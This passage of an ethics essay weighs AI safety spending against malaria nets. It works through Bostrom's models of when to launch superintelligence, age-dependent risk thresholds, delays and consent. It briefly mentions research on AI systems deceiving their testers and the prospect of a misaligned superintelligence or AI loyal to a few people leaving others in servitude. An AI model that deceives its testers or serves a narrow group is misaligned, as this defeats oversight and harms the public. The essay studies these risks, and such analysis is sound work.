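Full aggregation has no cutoff and therefore no crossing budget. If one adds up everyone's benefits, what matters is the years of life bought per dollar, so a small grant does as much good per dollar as a large one. A billion dollars' worth of nets gives children about 13 million years of life, at roughly $78 a year. A catastrophe ten years away would take about 290 billion years of life from people now alive, so AI safety work matches nets if it reduces the risk by 0.44 basis points per billion dollars. The conventional figure of one basis point per billion dollars is more than twice that threshold and buys life at about $34 a year.

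Lewis estimates the value of preventing extinction on a person-affecting view and gets a much higher cost. He takes the difference between life expectancy and average age, 32.5 years, as each person's remaining life, which gives 247 billion years for 7.6 billion people. His project saves about 330,000 of those years for $1 billion. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, he puts the average cost at $9,200 per year of life, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. The life table gives about 45 remaining years per person instead of 32.5, which would lower his average to about $6,600. He concludes that preventing extinction is worse value than the best global health programmes but better than much health spending in rich countries, and adds that we should be suspicious of a result that made it the best value of all.

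He also notes that a view that counts only people alive now makes the same spending less attractive each year, as some of them die and the people who replace them don't count. Some person-affecting views count everyone who will exist regardless of what we do. On those views, a catastrophe in 100 years would still harm everyone alive then, so its date matters much less. Counting these future people would strengthen the case for AI safety if claims are added together, but pairwise comparison would still consider each person's claim separately.

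Shulman and Thornley also count only deaths in the present generation for much of their argument. Starting from published estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war over the next century, they put an American's risk of dying in one of these disasters in the next decade at about 1%, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. On their cautious estimate, the spending would cut risk by 0.1 percentage points and save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit comes only after ten years and is discounted at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion, more than the $400 billion cost. About 80% of the years saved belong to Americans already alive, and their share, $517 billion, is enough to justify the spending. With the larger cut in risk,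 the department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

Jones reasons in the same way. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. The United States gave up about 4% of its GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, which carried a risk of death of about 0.3%. When he ran his model ten million times with randomly chosen inputs, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, without counting future generations. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, mostly where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner get an even larger figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs growth from AI against the risk of extinction. Even at very low probabilities of extinction, which they associate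 with Yann LeCun, they find it worth giving up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk. However, their planner looks ahead without limit, so the figure also depends on future generations.

These results don't contradict the comparison with nets, because they answer a different question. Shulman and Thornley ask whether Americans should pay for their own safety, and value an American life at $7 million or more. GiveWell estimates that nets can save a young Nigerian child for $5,875, about 1,200 times less. A programme can therefore be worth its cost to Americans and still save far fewer years of life per dollar than nets. Counting the benefits to everyone in the world, Shulman and Thornley's package costs between $500 and $2,500 per year of life. Even the lower figure is several times the price of a year from nets. Jones's best programme for a 1% risk costs about $50,000 per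 year of life.

The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package might be much more cost-effective than the rest, but they don't say how much of the reduction comes from each kind of spending. If the $10 billion for AI produced a fifth of the 0.5-point reduction, it would cost about $62 per year of life, slightly less than nets. So even someone who adds up every benefit needs to know how effective safety work is before ranking it above malaria aid.

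Valuing lives by what people would pay to protect them is also hard to justify to the child. Americans can pay more to reduce a risk because they have more money, and a contractualist would not accept this as a reason why their lives matter more. A government may have special duties to its own citizens, and Shulman and Thornley's argument is strong when the government would otherwise spend the money on its citizens' ordinary consumption. In that case, with Jones's baseline figures, some spending on AI safety is worthwhile whenever the risk of extinction is above about a third of one per cent, and taking the money from consumption does not reduce the budget for nets.

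## What older people stand to lose if safety means delay

An 80-year-old has almost nothing at stake in an AI catastrophe 25 years away, because she will almost certainly have died of something else by then. But she might gain a great deal if AI arrives soon and goes well. Very capable AI could speed up medical research enough to cure the diseases of old age, and anyone who dies while the world waits for a safer system would miss those cures. Some older people therefore have a claim against safety work that delays AI.

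Bostrom makes this argument in a February 2026 working paper. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and playing Russian roulette. A person can avoid the risk of roulette by not playing, but about 170,000 people die every day whether or not anyone builds AI. He compares humanity to a heart patient who must choose between dangerous surgery and dying of his disease.

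### The risk worth taking for a longer life

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes, medicine will hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

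(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, people would have 60 years left instead of 40, and the launch would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below a third. If each year after the launch were also twice as good as a year now, the 20-year gain would justify a risk of up to two-thirds.

The threshold falls if people value later years less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years and 40 years are worth about 18, so the threshold drops from 97% to 44%.

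Risk aversion matters less in Bostrom's model. He notes that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. He represents this by raising the number of years to the power of 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. That lowers the threshold from 97% to 93%, or from 33% to 26% for the 20-year gain. The adjustment may be too mild, because a person with 40 years left and this attitude to risk would still accept the coin flip if heads gave her 103 years and tails killed her, and many people would refuse.

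### How long it pays to wait

The next model allows a launch at any date. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. If the launch happens *t* years from now, the average person's expected remaining years are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, and r is the rate at which safety work lowers that risk. The first part of the formula gives the years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second part multiplies her chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years she could then expect to live.

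Waiting is worthwhile until another year of deaths costs more than another year of safety progress gains. That happens when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and p* is 18.6%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best delay is only eight months. The table gives Bostrom's results at this rate of progress. Each row after the first keeps the assumptions of the row above.

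| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after success twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Aversion to risk | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Faster safety progress does not always mean a longer wait. If researchers removed half of the remaining risk every year, a starting risk of 50% would justify a delay of 3.9 years, because the danger would soon be small. If they removed 1% a year, the basic model would launch immediately, because waiting would achieve so little. Long delays make sense only when the risk is very high and progress is slow but steady. (For a 95% risk and 1% progress, the paper's table gives 14.3 years, but its formula gives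 31.4.)

The short delays depend heavily on the assumed death rate. A rate of 2.5% a year would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, while 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the population. Both rates are compatible with an average of about 40 remaining years, because most people alive are young and will die decades from now. But the only lives lost to a short delay are those that end during it. With a death rate of 0.75%, p* falls from 18.6% to 6%, and the best delay from a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to about 11 years. The best delay is actually somewhat shorter than that, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Still, the case for hurrying is much weaker than it appears in the tables.

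The case for an immediate launch is still strong for the very old. At 10% progress, an 80-year-old, whose yearly chance of dying is 5.9%, gains from an immediate launch if the risk is below about 35%. A 30-year-old, whose yearly chance is 0.16%, should wait until the risk is below 1%, although this threshold rises as she gets older.

In his more elaborate models, Bostrom assumes that safety work will go fastest just after general AI exists, when researchers can study the real system instead of guessing at its design. In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the following year, and 5% a year after that. If general AI is five years away and the risk is 20% today, the best pause after it arrives is about nine months. If developers could also build it sooner, the best plan would be to skip the five-year wait and then pause for about 16 months.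 Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". These models use the same 2.5% death rate, so their pauses are probably too short as well.

### The threshold at each age

If someone has *e* years left and a successful launch would add *g* years, launching now instead of never raises her life expectancy when (1 − x) × (e + g) is greater than e. Her threshold is therefore

x = g / (e + g)

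The table applies this to the world life table. In the last column, g is whatever brings the person's remaining life to 1,400 years.

| Age | Years left without AI | Highest risk worth taking for 20 more years | Highest risk worth taking for a 1,400-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71.4 | 22% | 94.9% |
| 20 | 57.3 | 26% | 95.9% |
| 35 | 43.4 | 32% | 96.9% |
| 50 | 30.0 | 40% | 97.9% |
| 65 | 17.9 | 53% | 98.7% |
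| 80 | 8.5 | 70% | 99.4% |

If the gain is 20 more years of life, an 80-year-old should accept nearly three times as much risk as a 20-year-old, because she has much less to lose. If both could live 1,400 years, they should each accept almost any risk, because the years they would risk are a tiny fraction of the years they might gain.

Suppose a launch carries a 30% risk of death but would add 20 years to each person's life if it goes well. An 80-year-old gains 11.5 years of life expectancy and a 5-year-old loses 7.4. If claims depend only on years, pairwise comparison favours the launch, although it worsens the prospects of every child. If a fair innings is 70 years, the 80-year-old has no claim and the launch is wrong. The moral weight given to age therefore decides the result here, though it made little difference to a young adult's claim to safety work.

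Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. Giving priority to the worst off would then favour launching sooner. For the poor, he relies partly on the claim that they have fewer years left on average, even though poor countries have younger populations. Niger and Japan are a counterexample, since the median person in Niger has more years left than the median person in Japan. Poverty may be a reason to take risks for a better life, but the typical person in Niger can wait longer.

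### A two-year delay that halves the risk

Most real choices concern how soon to launch AI, not whether to launch it at all. Suppose a launch today has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a two-year delay would lower this to 5%. That is about the progress Bostrom assumes for the first two years after general AI exists. The delay is worth

years lived during the wait + chance of surviving it × 0.95 × years after a later launch − 0.90 × years after a launch now

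If success adds 20 years of life, a 20-year-old can expect 69.6 more years (0.90 × 77.3) with an immediate launch and 73.5 with a two-year delay, a gain of 3.9 years. An 80-year-old has about a 12% chance of dying during those two years, and the delay lowers her remaining life expectancy from 25.7 years to just under 25.

| Age | Effect of the delay if success adds 20 years | Effect if success gives a 1,400-year life |
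|---|---|---|
| 5 | Gains 4.6 years | Gains 69 years |
| 20 | Gains 3.9 years | Gains 69 years |
| 35 | Gains 3.2 years | Gains 67 years |
| 50 | Gains 2.4 years | Gains 59 years |
| 65 | Gains 1.4 years | Gains 27 years |
| 80 | Loses 9 months | Loses 86 years |

If success adds 20 years, the young child has the strongest of these claims, about six times as strong as the 80-year-old's claim against the delay. If success gives everyone 1,400 years, the 80-year-old's claim is the strongest, about a quarter stronger than the child's. The order changes at a gain somewhere between 250 and 300 years. Older people therefore have the stronger claim only if AI delivers something far beyond ordinary medical progress.

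Even with 1,400-year lives, the delay benefits everyone under about 70, more than nine in ten of the people alive. Strict pairwise comparison would still rule out the delay for the sake of the very old. Partial aggregation would allow it, because billions of young people have claims about 80% as strong as the 80-year-old's.

The person with the most to lose from the delay may be a dying patient of any age, rather than an old person. A patient with one year to live can expect about 19 years from an immediate launch that adds 20, but only her one year if the launch comes later. She loses 18 years, nearly four times what the child gains. On strict pairwise comparison, her claim would block the delay even if AI lengthened lives only modestly. But this assumes that the cure would reach her within a year. Bostrom points out that new medicines need clinical trials and then more time to reach most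 of the world, so he doubts that AI just short of general AI would quickly lower death rates. If superintelligence faced the same obstacles, this patient would die before the cure arrived even with an immediate launch, and would have no claim against the delay.

Halving the risk in two years is also optimistic if the delay comes before general AI exists. If safety work removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, a two-year delay would lower a 10% risk only to 8.1%. With 1,400-year lives, everyone over about 60 would lose from that delay. Older people therefore have much more reason to object to an early pause than to a late one.

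### Safety work that costs no time

Safety research often doesn't delay the launch of AI systems. A donor can pay researchers to study how these systems deceive their testers while companies keep building them. If the research lowers the risk, everyone alive at the launch benefits, including the very old.

The prospect of life extension makes this benefit much larger for them. If a successful launch gives people 1,400 years, cutting the risk by one basis point is worth 51 days to anyone alive at the time. An 80-year-old has about a 40% chance of living another ten years, so if the launch is ten years away, the cut is worth about 20 days to her. Without life extension, it would be worth only an hour and a half. For a 5-year-old, life extension raises the benefit from just over two days to about 51. The child's claim is then two and a half times as strong as the 80-year-old's, instead of 36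 times as strong.

The prospect of longer lives does much less to strengthen claims to AI safety against claims to bed nets, because a child saved from malaria might also live to see the launch, which makes the net worth far more to her. With a 10% risk of catastrophe in ten years, safety work would have to lower the risk by about 0.4 percentage points to match a net, compared with 0.54 if AI is only a threat.

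That assumes the child would get the new medicine. One reader of Bostrom's paper suggested that only billionaires might get it. If 3,000 people lived for 1,400 years and nobody else gained anything, the world's average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Unequal access would also distort the comparison with nets. If a child in a rich country expected to live 1,400 years and a child in Nigeria expected an ordinary life, cutting the risk of death from AI by about 2.4 basis points would give the rich child as strong a claim as the Nigerian child has to a net. A contractualist should be suspicious of that result, since the rich child's claim would be strong only because others had denied the Nigerian child the medicine.

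Slowing AI down is a different kind of intervention, which includes moratoriums and perhaps measures that governments adopt for other reasons, such as taxes on data centres or limits on chip exports. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, some countries might cheat or exempt military projects, and computing power might keep growing, so that progress would be explosive when the pause ended. He thinks the least dangerous pause is one where a leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any such lead is now only a few months. A worldwide ban could last longer but might become permanent. He adds that if the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades.

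Older people thus have a strong claim to research that makes AI safer without changing the launch date, and may have a claim against a long pause. An organisation that does such research and also works for a long pause gives them reasons both to support and to oppose it. Research that makes AI easier to use could bring the launch forward, and if it also lowered the risk, the oldest would benefit from both the earlier launch and the greater safety.

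### Objections to the timing model

One critic argued that the model would also justify killing most people to extend a few lives. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can be read as the share of humanity a launch is expected to kill. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years would then score the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. The critic thought almost everyone would find the first launch abhorrent, and that the second was worse because humanity might not survive it.

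Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random group of people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The critic answered that launching at high risk is also optimal in the later models. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and safety progress is 5% a year, the best time to launch in the basic timing model is when the risk is still 32%.

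Bostrom's replies are reasonable, but the one about unequal outcomes doesn't work on a purely ex ante theory. If the victims are chosen at random, each person has the same prospects under both deals, and so the same claim. This is the problem of the sky roulette wheel on a much larger scale. On an ex post theory the deals differ, because the first is certain to produce billions of victims with full-strength claims.

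Another reader objected that the paper treats superintelligence as the only route to much longer lives. Bostrom does consider other medical advances that would lower death rates. He writes that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, but he never estimates how likely such an advance is. In the comments he agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), would be a good reason to wait longer. But he said longevity research had been slow so far and few people choose cryonics, and he worried that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might come first.

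The missing estimate matters most for the young. If there is a 10% chance that ordinary medicine will one day give today's 20-year-old a 1,400-year life, her expected remaining life without superintelligence rises from 57 years to about 190, and the highest risk worth taking falls from 96% to 86%. If the chance is 50%, that threshold falls to 48%. An 80-year-old would probably die before the advance came, so her threshold would hardly change. Progress in medicine would therefore widen the disagreement between young and old.

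A third objection is that people want things besides a long life, such as a good future for their children. Bostrom answers that people also love their parents and grandparents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, so the two concerns may roughly cancel out. Whether they do depends on how much each side has at stake. In the case of a two-year delay and a 20-year gain, the 80-year-old loses nine months and her 5-year-old grandchild gains 4.6 years. She should want the delay if she cares about the child's years at least a sixth as much as her own. With 1,400-year lives, she would have to care about the child's years more than her own if she had one grandchild, but only a little over 60% as much if she had two.

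The individualist restriction, however, does not allow a grandmother to add her grandchild's loss to her own claim. The child already has a claim, and counting the loss again would give more weight to children with large families.

Concern for people not yet born would also lengthen the wait. One reader recalculated the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the launch moves from eight months to 11 years away. Expected remaining life falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch falls by about two-thirds, from about 19% to 6%.

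The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of building one could be higher than his thresholds. But some survivors might prefer to have died. A reader argued that AI loyal to a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude. Even a small chance of that could lower the thresholds considerably, particularly if the victims also lived for 1,400 years.

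### Better prospects and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, criticises his longtime influence Bostrom for considering only people alive today and for measuring their well-being instead of asking what they want. Häggström thinks that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to override that preference for people's own good, and he cannot support doing so. He also accuses Bostrom of setting himself up to argue for speed while denying that he recommends it.

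Bostrom said in the paper that the analysis does not support any particular policy. He told other critics that he would not endorse a view limited to existing people as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth working out separately. That is a fair defence of the method. However, his claim in the paper's heart-surgery comparison is broader, because he makes it without the condition that only existing people matter.

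Häggström's most important objection is that the paper does not discuss consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks superintelligence should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A heart patient decides whether to have an operation, and a surgeon who operates against his will wrongs him even if the operation improves his chances. Launching superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including people who would have refused it.

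Contractualism does not require actual consent, but it does require justifying the risk to each person, and a better average prospect is not enough to do that. If the risk of death is 30% and survivors gain 20 years, the average living person gains about half a year of life expectancy, but a 5-year-old loses more than seven years. The improved average gives her no reason to accept that loss. The launch is easier to defend if the risk is below 22%, since almost everyone can then expect a longer life. Even so, someone could object that she had no say in the risk and could not avoid it, whereas most people can refuse surgery.

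The 80-year-old has not agreed to wait either. She would vote against a delay and may die during it, but she would probably be outvoted, because most people are young enough to benefit from waiting. However, a delay leaves her with the life she would have had without superintelligence, while a failed launch takes away the life a child would have had. People who think killing is worse than failing to save therefore have a reason to give the child's objection more weight. That reason is weaker if the 80-year-old would lose 86 expected years rather than nine months, but neither loss gives her a reason to oppose safety work that leaves the launch date unchanged.
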